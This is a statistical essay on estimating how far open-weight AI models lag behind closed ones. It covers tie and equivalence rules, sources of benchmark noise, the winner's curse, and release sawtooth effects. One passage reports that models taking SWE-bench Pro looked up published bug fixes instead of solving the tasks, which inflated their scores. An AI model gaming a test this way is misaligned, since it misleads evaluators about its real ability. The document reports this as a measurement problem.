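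Imprecise scores for the leader's models also shorten the estimated lag. Suppose the follower scores 150 and the leader releases a model that scores 153, then one that scores 154. If the standard errors of the two differences are 1.5 and 3 points, the margins for a tie are 2.5 and 4.9 points. The follower is then significantly worse than the first model but tied with the second. Because Epoch AI's rule uses the most recent tie, it would count the follower as having caught up with the second model, even though that model has the higher score.

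### The case for counting ties

Under the exact rule, noise gives a follower that is truly equal to the leader only a 50% chance of scoring at least as high. If it scores lower, its measured lag keeps growing until its developer releases a better model. The tie rule raises the chance of a match to 95%, however noisy the scores are. The analyst still has to choose the 5% threshold, but not a margin in points.

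The tie rule is also the right one for some questions. A government deciding how soon to prepare for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities may want to know the earliest date such a model could plausibly exist, and for that purpose missing a real match is worse than counting a false one.

Epoch AI describes a tied follower as having "plausibly caught up". On any one day, the rule gives the shortest lag consistent with the scores, which is close to the lower end of a confidence interval for the lag. An average of these lower ends is also likely to be too low. The four months from May are therefore better read as a low estimate, and the six months by exact score as closer to a central one. Epoch AI published both figures, which is much more informative than giving the four months alone.

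### Equivalence tests

The tie rule counts a follower as having matched the leader unless the data show that it is worse. An equivalence test reverses this burden of proof by counting a match only if the data show that the follower is close enough to the leader.

The analyst first chooses a margin m, the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice. The follower then matches if the data rule out a larger shortfall. With a paired bootstrap, that means the follower must come within m points of the leader, or beat it, in at least 95% of refits. For errors that follow a bell curve, the condition is

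L − f ≤ m − 1.64 × s

(A full equivalence test would also rule out that the follower is better by more than m. That doesn't matter for a lag, so only half of the test is necessary. Medical researchers call this half a non-inferiority test.)

The standard error now counts against the follower. With a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1, the follower may score up to 1.4 points below the leader. With a standard error of 3, it has to score at least 1.9 points above it. Applied to GLM-5.1 on 7 April, the rules give these lags, counted from the first better closed model:

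| Match rule | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 243 days | 243 days |
| Fixed margin of 3 points | 140 days | 140 days |
| Statistical tie | 140 days | 61 days |
| Equivalence within 3 points | 140 days | 301 days |

The tie rule and the equivalence test agree when scores are precise, but differ by eight months for the same model on the same day when scores are noisy. An equivalence test can never give a shorter lag than a fixed margin of the same size, but it can give a shorter lag than the exact rule if the margin m is large compared with the error.

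An equivalence test suits anyone who needs to be sure that the follower has caught up, such as a company about to replace a closed model with an open-weight one. More testing tends to make a match harder to keep under the tie rule, but it would make a match easier to prove with an equivalence test, so the follower's developer would have a reason to submit its model to more tests.

However, the test can miss real matches. With a 3-point margin, a follower truly equal to the leader passes 91% of the time if the standard error is 1 point, but only 26% of the time if it is 3 points. With the larger error, most of the measured lag could be time spent waiting for a follower good enough to pass despite the noise.

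Widening the margin, m, helps only up to a point. With a standard error of 3 points, m must be at least 4.9 points for a follower with exactly the leader's score to count as a match. The frontier advances by less than that in four months, so a match within that margin would provide little information about a four-month lag.

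## How much scores vary and what that means in months

The tie rule and the equivalence test both depend on s, the standard error of the difference between two scores, so anyone who uses them needs to know how large s is for a real test.

Part of the error in a score comes from which questions are in the test, and part from random variation in the model's answers. Standard formulas estimate both. The evaluator's setup and the choice of company serving an open-weight model can each change a score just as much, but no formula estimates those effects. Refitting an index such as the ECI adds further error.

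### Which questions are in the test

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions its authors could have written. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. On a test with 30 questions, such as the AIME mathematics competition, the same score has a standard error of 7.3 points and a 90% confidence interval from 68% to 92%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

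Most of the methods in this section come from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applied standard statistics to tests of language models. The simple formula has two weaknesses that matter for real tests.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a perfect score gives a standard error of zero, yet a model that can answer only 90% of such questions would have a 4% chance of getting all 30 right on a 30-question test.

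The formula also assumes the questions are unrelated. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard error of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

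The effect is weaker when the related questions have less in common. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu found a standard error of 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random, and 9.0 for 40 tasks from two repositories.

### Luck in the model's answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. They report standard deviations between runs (the typical distance from the average) of 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the tests of 30 and 40 questions.

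The upper end of that range looks too high. If luck on each of 30 questions is independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, and in the same paper's table of ten-run results, no model's standard deviation on AIME 2024 exceeds 8.9. Fifteen points is more plausibly the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Even so, a single run of a 30-question test is weak evidence of a difference of a few points.

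Scores on longer tests vary less, but still more than leaderboards suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tried each model with two sets of tools and two levels of randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

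Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in how servers process a request can still change a word, and when a model works through many steps, an early change can lead it to a different solution.

A model's overall score can stay steady even when luck changes its results on individual cases. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, five runs of GLM-5.1, the model in the earlier examples, averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The good and bad luck on those 16 cases mostly cancelled out in the total. A single long task has no other results to offset good or bad luck. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80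 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### What repeated runs can fix

Averaging several runs reduces the luck in the answers but does nothing about the choice of questions. Miller's analysis separates the two:

standard error = √((Q + R / K) / n)

Here K is the number of runs, Q is the variance in the model's chance of success from one question to the next, and R is the variance from luck in answering a given question. For a single run of right-or-wrong questions, Q + R equals p × (1 − p), which gives the simple formula again.

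Suppose a model scores 80% on 198 questions and the evaluator runs the test ten times. If the model always gets the same questions right, R is zero and the standard error stays at 2.8 points. If it has an 80% chance on every question, Q is zero and the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

Real models are in between. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, one of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The simple formula gives a total error of 8.3 points for a single run. Removing the variation between runs leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, which comes from the choice of questions and would not shrink with more runs.

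The variation between runs is therefore only part of the error. The 0.9 points for GLM-5.1 don't include the error from the choice of the 32 test cases, which could easily be larger.

Some published error bars also seem to wrongly count ten answers to one question as ten separate questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gives a standard error for almost every score. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model can earn up to 16 flags by building increasingly powerful attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the flags, with a stated standard error of 0.9 points.

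The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points for about 2,000 unrelated results, or roughly three runs of 41 × 16 flags. But flags for the same flaw are closely related. If a model always earned either all of a flaw's flags or none, the standard error would be 6.4 points. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and probably well above 0.9.

### Testing both models on the same questions

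Models tend to fail on the same questions, so part of the error cancels when both take the same test. With s₁ and s₂ as the two standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

s = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. For two models that both score 80% on 198 questions, s is 4.0 points if r is zero and 2.8 points if r is 0.5.

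A correlation of about 0.5 seems typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for many tests, the standard error of the difference with one run each is about the same as that of a single score. The formula makes the two standard errors equal when r is 0.5 and both scores are equally precise.

Pairing works best together with repeated runs. Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and two models that get about half of them right. The smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level is:

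| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the error from the choice of questions, and repeated runs remove most of the rest.

If the true difference between two models is just large enough to be significant, a test will still miss it half the time. Miller works out how large the true difference has to be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. For 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, and models whose chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, it has to be about 13 points with one run and 7 with ten. (Miller's own figure for ten runs is 7.5, because an arithmetic error makes the variance slightly too large.) A test of this size can't show whether a follower has closed a gap of three or four points.

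The leader's model in a lag estimate is often many months old, and its developer may withdraw it. Pairing its results with another model's requires its answers to each question, not just its total score, so evaluators should keep those answers.

### Prompts, tools and computing limits

Two evaluators can run a benchmark with the same name and still test a model quite differently. Adding questions does not fix this, because the setup can affect every question.

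On simple tests, prompts matter less than they used to. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 questions those differences were not statistically significant. CAISI saw a larger effect in mathematics, where scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

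The software that gives a model its tools and instructions, often called a scaffold, can matter much more. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the score of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Using the same scaffold for both models would not remove all of the error from a comparison between them, because a scaffold may suit one model better than the other.

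The computer that runs the test can change the result too. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It varied the memory and processing power available for each task across six levels and kept everything else the same.

At the strictest level, the system stopped any task that exceeded its memory allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. With no limit, only 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 points higher. Most of the gain came after the allowance passed three times the recommended amount. Below that level, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes in tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Above it, the model could install large software packages and run heavier programs, which made the test easier.

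The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads of less than 3 points deserve scepticism unless the setups are known to match. Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's staff noticed scores changing with the time of day too, but did not measure by how much.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Some of that difference is due to chance. If a model's runs have a standard deviation of 6 points and each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by about four points even if the cluster had no effect.

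A test can also change between the leader's release and the follower's. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in May for version 2.1, after which agents solved several tasks that none had solved before. Version 4.0 set new time, memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method, and dropped tasks that had become too easy. An analyst who compares a follower's score on a new version with a leader's score on an old one would mistake these changes for progress by the follower.

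Some tests have deeper faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test related to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that models taking SWE-bench Pro often looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked this, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 19.

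### The company serving an open-weight model

Evaluators usually access a closed model through its developer, but many companies host open-weight models, and some do it better than others. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each, and concluded that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in evaluation results.

Most of the causes were ordinary faults. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy. One never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. It doesn't normally do that for the scores it publishes, so the effect on those scores should be smaller.

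*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that host gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025 and 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality. The AIME gap equals about three questions out of 30, so luck could account for much of it unless each score is an average over many runs.

Hosting faults mostly lower scores, and they mostly affect open-weight models, so they make the lag behind closed models look longer than it is. The bias is probably worst just after a release. Epoch AI found that hosts served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. A follower could appear to catch up in the weeks after a release only because hosts had fixed their software.

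Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, then checked the setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two tests. This costs more than using a host, and few evaluators have enough hardware for the largest models.

### Refits of an index

Combining many benchmarks into an index averages out some of these errors, but refitting the index adds others. Epoch AI published one table of ECI scores with its October 2025 estimate and another in May 2026. The models below had not changed in between.

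| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.09 | 129.36 | +0.27 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.84 | 140.60 | +5.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.63 | 142.19 | +2.56 |
| o3 (high effort) | 144.16 | 147.27 | +3.11 |
| Grok 4 | 145.77 | 147.43 | +1.66 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.00 | 150.00 | Fixed |

The October table lists separate scores for o3 at high and medium effort, while the May table combines all of o3's settings into one score, so the o3 scores are not exactly comparable. But combining settings can't fully explain the rise in scores, because DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 also rose and each had only one scored version in each table.

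The gaps between models changed because their scores rose by different amounts. o3's lead over DeepSeek-R1 grew from 4.5 points to 5.1, but its lead over Kimi K2 shrank from 9.3 to 6.7. That 2.6-point drop equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Taking the leader's score from one table and the follower's from the other could cause a larger error. For example, o3's October score and DeepSeek-R1's May score are only 2 points apart.

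### From points to months

An error in points converts to months the same way a score gap does, by dividing by the slope, which is about 1.2 points a month at the ECI frontier. By the previous section's estimate, a typical difference between two ECI scores has a standard error of one to two points. A lag based on one pair of models therefore has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.7 months, and its 90% interval extends 1.4 to 2.8 months to either side. For a lag of four months, the wider interval runs from about one month to seven.

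For a single benchmark, the slope depends on how close the models are to the top. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, a model's expected score rises by α × p × (1 − p) for each ECI point, where α is the steepness of the benchmark. If the frontier gains v ECI points a month, the score rises by v × α × p × (1 − p) a month. Dividing the standard error by this slope gives

error in months ≈ 1 / (v × α × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

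The table applies this to a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with an α of about 0.2.

| Accuracy | Progress per month | Standard error, 198 questions | In months | Standard error, 30 questions | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 points | 3.6 points | 0.6 | 9.1 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.8 | 7.3 points | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 | 4.0 points | 3.6 |
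| 98% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 2.2 | 2.6 points | 5.6 |

By Wang's rule, the same figures apply to the difference between two models that each took the same test once. These figures are optimistic because ARC-AGI is unusually good at separating models. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, where α is about 0.08, the errors in months would be two and a half times as large. The table also leaves out the effects of the setup and the host. At 80% accuracy on the steeper benchmark, a 6-point change in the score, like the one Anthropic produced by changing the computing limits, would equal another 1.6 months.

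### Tests near their ceiling

As accuracy rises from 50% to 98%, the standard error in points falls by almost three quarters, but the error in months more than triples, because the slope (the points gained per month) shrinks faster than the error in points. At 100% the slope is zero, so the score can't be converted to months. A perfect score shows that a model is above some level, but not how far above.

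In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, all five models in the main table scored between 95% and 100% on each of three mathematics tests. On one of these tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, higher than two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos Preview (95.0%) and Opus 4.8 (95.7%). Going by exact score on that test, GLM-5.2 would have no lag behind either of them. Yet across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

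PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language, separates the models much more clearly. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The standard error of GLM-5.2's score was 4.5 points, several times larger than on the mathematics tests, but still small compared with the 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

When estimating a lag, a low ratio of error to slope is therefore a better reason to choose a benchmark than a small error bar. This criterion favours benchmarks that the leader's recent models pass about half the time. An index built on S-shaped curves partly applies it automatically, because a benchmark near its ceiling has little effect on a model's position in the index.

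## First crossings and the bias from lucky scores

The match rules above all start from a follower's model and look for the leader's model that it equals. Another method starts from the benchmark. The analyst picks a grid of thresholds, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up the scale, and finds the first model from each group to reach each one. The lag at a threshold T is then

lag at T = date the follower first reached T − date the leader first reached T

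Both groups have to reach the same score, so there is no margin to choose. One benchmark can also give many lags.

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model over several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model over some of the same thresholds, so the lag at each of those was 4.3 months.

### Ihle's study of 17 benchmarks

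*How far behind are open models?* (2026), co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, applied this method to 17 benchmarks and got about 110 data points. Nine of the benchmarks are public and eight are private, meaning that outsiders can't download the questions. Most thresholds are 5 percentage points apart, but those for ARC-AGI-2, where several scores were close together, are more finely spaced. A test by the evaluator METR measures how long a task a model can complete, so its thresholds are lengths of time.

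Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the first model recorded as crossing a threshold may not be the first that could have crossed it. The authors rejected the data point for a threshold if they judged that a major model missing from the data would probably have changed the lag significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the authors overruled some of them, always to accept a point that it had rejected.

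If the same pair of models was first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the paper counted the pair once. It left out thresholds that no open-weight model had reached yet, and dated each lag to the release of the open-weight model. It drew one smoothed curve through the private results and another through the public results, each with a 90% bootstrap band.

In May 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since. The authors think the lag on private benchmarks is longer because developers of open-weight models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to known tests, or both.

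Some of the difference may come from the scores themselves. The study's audit found that a single independent evaluator had run every model in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, all the open-weight first crossings rest on self-reported scores, which could make the public lag too short. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise OpenAI's scores and make the private lag too long.

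Researchers can avoid missing models by running them all. The WeirdML team did this for *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, testing every major model they could find, back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. But a single benchmark gives few crossings to count.

### One release, several crossings

A strong release can cross several thresholds at once. In Epoch AI's September data, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.33. The best earlier Chinese model scores 153.55, so K3 was the first Chinese model to cross each of the four whole-number thresholds from 154 to 157.

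| Threshold | First US model to reach it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 11 December 2025 | 217 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 11 December 2025 | 217 days |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) | 5 February 2026 | 161 days |
| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 5 March 2026 | 133 days |

These four lags all depend on one release date. If Moonshot had released K3 a month later, all four would be a month longer. A grid with lines every half point would give seven lags, and one with lines every tenth of a point would give 38, but they would still come from the same three pairs of models. A finer grid makes the average depend less on where the lines fall, but it adds no information about release dates.

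Counting each pair once leaves three lags, averaging 170 days. That is still longer than K3's lag at its own score, 133 days, because US models reached the lower thresholds earlier and no Chinese model reached them until K3 did. A reader of Ihle's study noticed the same effect and asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. The authors replied that K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but that its release had closed a gap of about ten months. The study's estimate of 8 to 10 months therefore describes how long gaps lasted before an open-weight model closed them, and probably overstates how far behind the best open-weight model was on the day it came out.

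*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) avoids this by measuring one lag per release, at the follower's own score. On the index it uses, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier.

Data points that share a release also make an average look more certain than it is. If each release contributes k points, and the correlation between points from the same release is r, then n points carry about as much information as

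n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

unrelated ones. With 110 points, four per release and a correlation of 0.5, that is 44, and the error range should be about 1.6 times as wide as for 110 unrelated points. Ihle's study removes repeated pairs only within a benchmark, so R1 and o1-preview can contribute the same 4.3 months on one benchmark after another.

A bootstrap that redraws individual points ignores this and gives bands that are too narrow. Redrawing whole releases, each with all its points, fixes the problem. The overlap also weakens one of the authors' arguments, that the similar trends on private and public benchmarks are a sign that the trend is real because the two sets have no benchmark in common. Many of the same releases appear in both sets, so a strong model such as R1 can lower both curves at once.

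### Just above or just below a line

Suppose the leader reached 50% on 1 January, and the follower releases a model on 1 July. If the model scores 51%, the lag at the 50% threshold is six months. If it scores 49%, and the follower's next model is released on 1 November and passes, the lag is ten months. On a test with 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so luck could easily make the difference between 49% and 51%.

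The leader's crossing dates are just as sensitive to small changes in score. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.19 in the data behind Epoch AI's May estimate and 155.07 in the September data. With the May scores, the first US model over 155 came out on 5 February 2026 instead of 11 December 2025, which would shorten K3's lag at that threshold from 217 days to 161. GPT-5.2 Pro's 90% interval in the September data runs from 153.04 to 157.24, which includes all four thresholds in the table.

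Such errors tend to make crossings too early. They would mostly cancel in an average over many thresholds if they were equally likely to move a crossing earlier or later.

### Why the first model over a line tends to be lucky

Suppose the leader releases one model a month, each truly 1.17 points better than the last, which is the recent pace of the ECI frontier. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. A month before the leader truly reaches a line, its newest model is 1.17 points short but has a 28% chance of scoring above the line. The model before that has a 12% chance, and the one before that 4%. In total, the chance that at least one model scores above the line before the leader truly reaches it is 40%. If the leader releases two such models a month, the chance is 64%.

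Lucky scores bias a frontier upward because it never falls. A lucky score that raises the frontier stays there until another model scores higher, while an unlucky score leaves the frontier unchanged. The best of several noisy scores therefore tends to overstate the model's ability, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

The size of the bias is easiest to work out for k equally good models whose scores have independent errors with the same standard error. On average, the best score is e(k) standard errors above the models' true level, where

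e(k) = k × ∫ x × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is, as before, the share below x. Any of the k models could have the best score. A model with an error of x has the best score if the other k − 1 errors are all smaller, which has probability Φ(x)^(k−1). The integral averages over every possible winning error. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second-best score and lower ranks.

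For two models, there is a shortcut. The better score is above the average of the two by half the distance between them. That distance averages 1.13 standard errors, so the bias is 0.56. For more models, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the exact values:

| Equally good models | Average bias of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
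| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The bias from lucky scores grows fastest over the first few models. Going from one model to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from ten to a hundred adds less than one.

### Ten leader models and three follower models

A lag compares two frontiers, so it is biased when lucky scores raise one frontier more than the other. Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good leader models and three equally good follower models, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the leader's best score is 1.54 standard errors (3.1 points) too high, and the follower's is 0.85 standard errors (1.7 points) too high. The score gap is therefore 1.4 points too large on average. If scores rise by 1.17 points a month, this makes the estimated lag 1.2 months too long.

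More generally,

bias in months = (e(k₁) × s₁ − e(k₂) × s₂) / slope

where k₁ and s₁ are the number of leader models and their standard error, and k₂ and s₂ are the same for the follower.

The bias is smaller in practice, partly because errors that all models share don't help one model beat another. Only the error specific to each model contributes to the bias. For the ECI, a standard error of one to two points for the difference between two models implies a standard error of 0.7 to 1.4 points for each model's score. With ten leader models and three follower models, the bias would then be 0.4 to 0.8 months.

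Models that score far below the best also hardly affect this bias, because luck won't give them the top score. Epoch AI's September data include 35 US and 22 Chinese models from 2026, but only four US models are within 1.5 points of the best US score, and only two Chinese models are that close to the best Chinese score. Treating these close competitors as equally good gives a bias of about nine to 17 days.

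In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 real leaderboards. They resampled a smaller set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again on that set, and measured how much better the new winner did on it than on the full test. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full test to estimate the bias.

On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A first crossing dated by one of these small rises is unreliable, because the new record holder may be no better than the previous one. Across the 14 leaderboards, the bias ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50.

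Keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce the bias, because it comes from random error. It may therefore affect both halves of Ihle's study, and the authors warn that it could favour closed models because most benchmarks test more of them. This could explain a little of the difference between private and public benchmarks if the private ones test fewer open-weight models. But a bias of around one month can't account for most of the difference, which is about four months.

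### Which way the bias runs

The lag looks longer when more leader models are tested and shorter when more follower models are tested. If both sides have the same number of close competitors and equally large errors, the biases cancel. Noisier follower scores can make the lag look too short even when more leader models are tested. With a standard error of 4 points for the three follower models and 2 points for the ten leader models, the follower's best score is inflated slightly more than the leader's, and the estimated lag is about a week too short.

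Developers can also produce a winner's curse with a single model by running a test several times and publishing the best result. In the repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified described earlier, the best of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst, so it was probably about 1 to 3 points above the average. The lag will look too short if the follower's developer reports its best run while an independent evaluator runs the leader's model once, and too long if the roles are reversed. When both developers report their best runs, the biases partly cancel, but the developer that tries more runs gains more.

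### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to retest the first model that crossed the line. The new score has no winner's curse, because the model's luck in the first test doesn't carry over. The retest needs new questions, since the model may have been lucky in which questions the first test included. The new score should replace the old one, because averaging the two keeps half of the bias. If the model now falls below the line, the next candidate needs a retest too, and the developer may already have withdrawn that candidate.

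Analysts who have each model's result on every task can estimate the bias without new tests. Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score:

| Correction to the winner's score | Average bias left | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinking scores toward the average model | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
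| Redrawing a smaller set of tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Splitting the tasks in half | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Splitting means repeatedly picking the winner on one half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. This removes nearly all the bias, but the correction is noisier because each half is small. Xu and colleagues' own method, which redraws a smaller set of tasks, leaves slightly more bias but has a smaller total error. It can overcorrect when one model is clearly the best. No method gets the typical error far below 1.5 points, because random error remains after the bias is removed.

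Shrinking a score means moving it part of the way toward what the analyst would have expected without the test. For a frontier, the natural expectation is the trend:

adjusted score = trend + w × (score − trend), with w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error and t is how much models truly vary around the trend. If the trend is at 154, a model scores 157, and s and t are both 2 points, the adjusted score is 155.5. The drawback is that this shrinks a real breakthrough just as much as a lucky score. In the simulations, shrinking removed only 22% of the bias, probably because it pulled scores toward the average of 173 very different models. With such a wide spread, w is close to 1 and scores barely move. Shrinking toward the trend should remove more of the bias, because models near the frontier are much closer to the trend than to the average model.

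Another option is to count a crossing only when two models from the group are over the line. This guards against a single lucky score, but it can make the lag more biased. The second-best score among ten equally good models is still 1.00 standard errors too high on average, while the second-best among three has no bias. In the example with ten leader models and three follower models, the bias in the lag rises from 1.2 months to 1.7. The follower may also take months to release a second model that good.

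Requiring two runs of the same model to score over the line avoids that delay but doubles the amount of testing. Like any repeated run, it removes only luck in the model's answers. The rule is also strict, because a model whose true score is exactly on the line has at best an even chance of passing, and only a one in four chance if the runs are independent.

A longer test reduces both the bias and the random error, but halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. It takes less work to test equal numbers of close competitors from each group, chosen before seeing any scores. But this could leave out the leader's best model, which would make the estimated lag too short.

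## Infrequent releases and how the lag moves between them

Even if every score were exact, a lag would still change from day to day, because developers release models only now and then. On 4 November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka counted the model as 64 days behind the best closed models. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed, although the model's score had not changed.

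The running lag is the lag recomputed every day. It grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops, which makes a sawtooth shape on a chart.

### One tooth of the saw

For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September.

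The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Like the ECI, the index uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model at the reasoning effort where it scored highest. This probably slightly overstates the scores of models with many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

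On release day, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, but it did not advance the open-weight frontier because K3.1 Pro already scored higher than Ergo's 323.

These release-day lags are the low points of the saw. The high points depend on how long the follower then waits. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If no other open-weight model beat K3 in between, the running lag went like this:

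| Date | Best open-weight model | Running lag |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 194 days |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimated lag could have fallen from more than six months on 3 November to two months the next day. A chart of only release-day lags, like the one Haselhorst made for the ECI, leaves out the peaks just before each release.

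Readers can remove this effect by subtracting the age of the follower's model from the quoted lag. K3.1 Pro was 29 days old on 3 December, so the quoted lag of 93 days becomes 64 days at release.

New releases by the leader do not affect the running lag once the leader has passed the follower's score. By 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, which was 31 points above the follower's 337. That score did not change the date when a closed model first reached 337, which is the date the lag is measured from.

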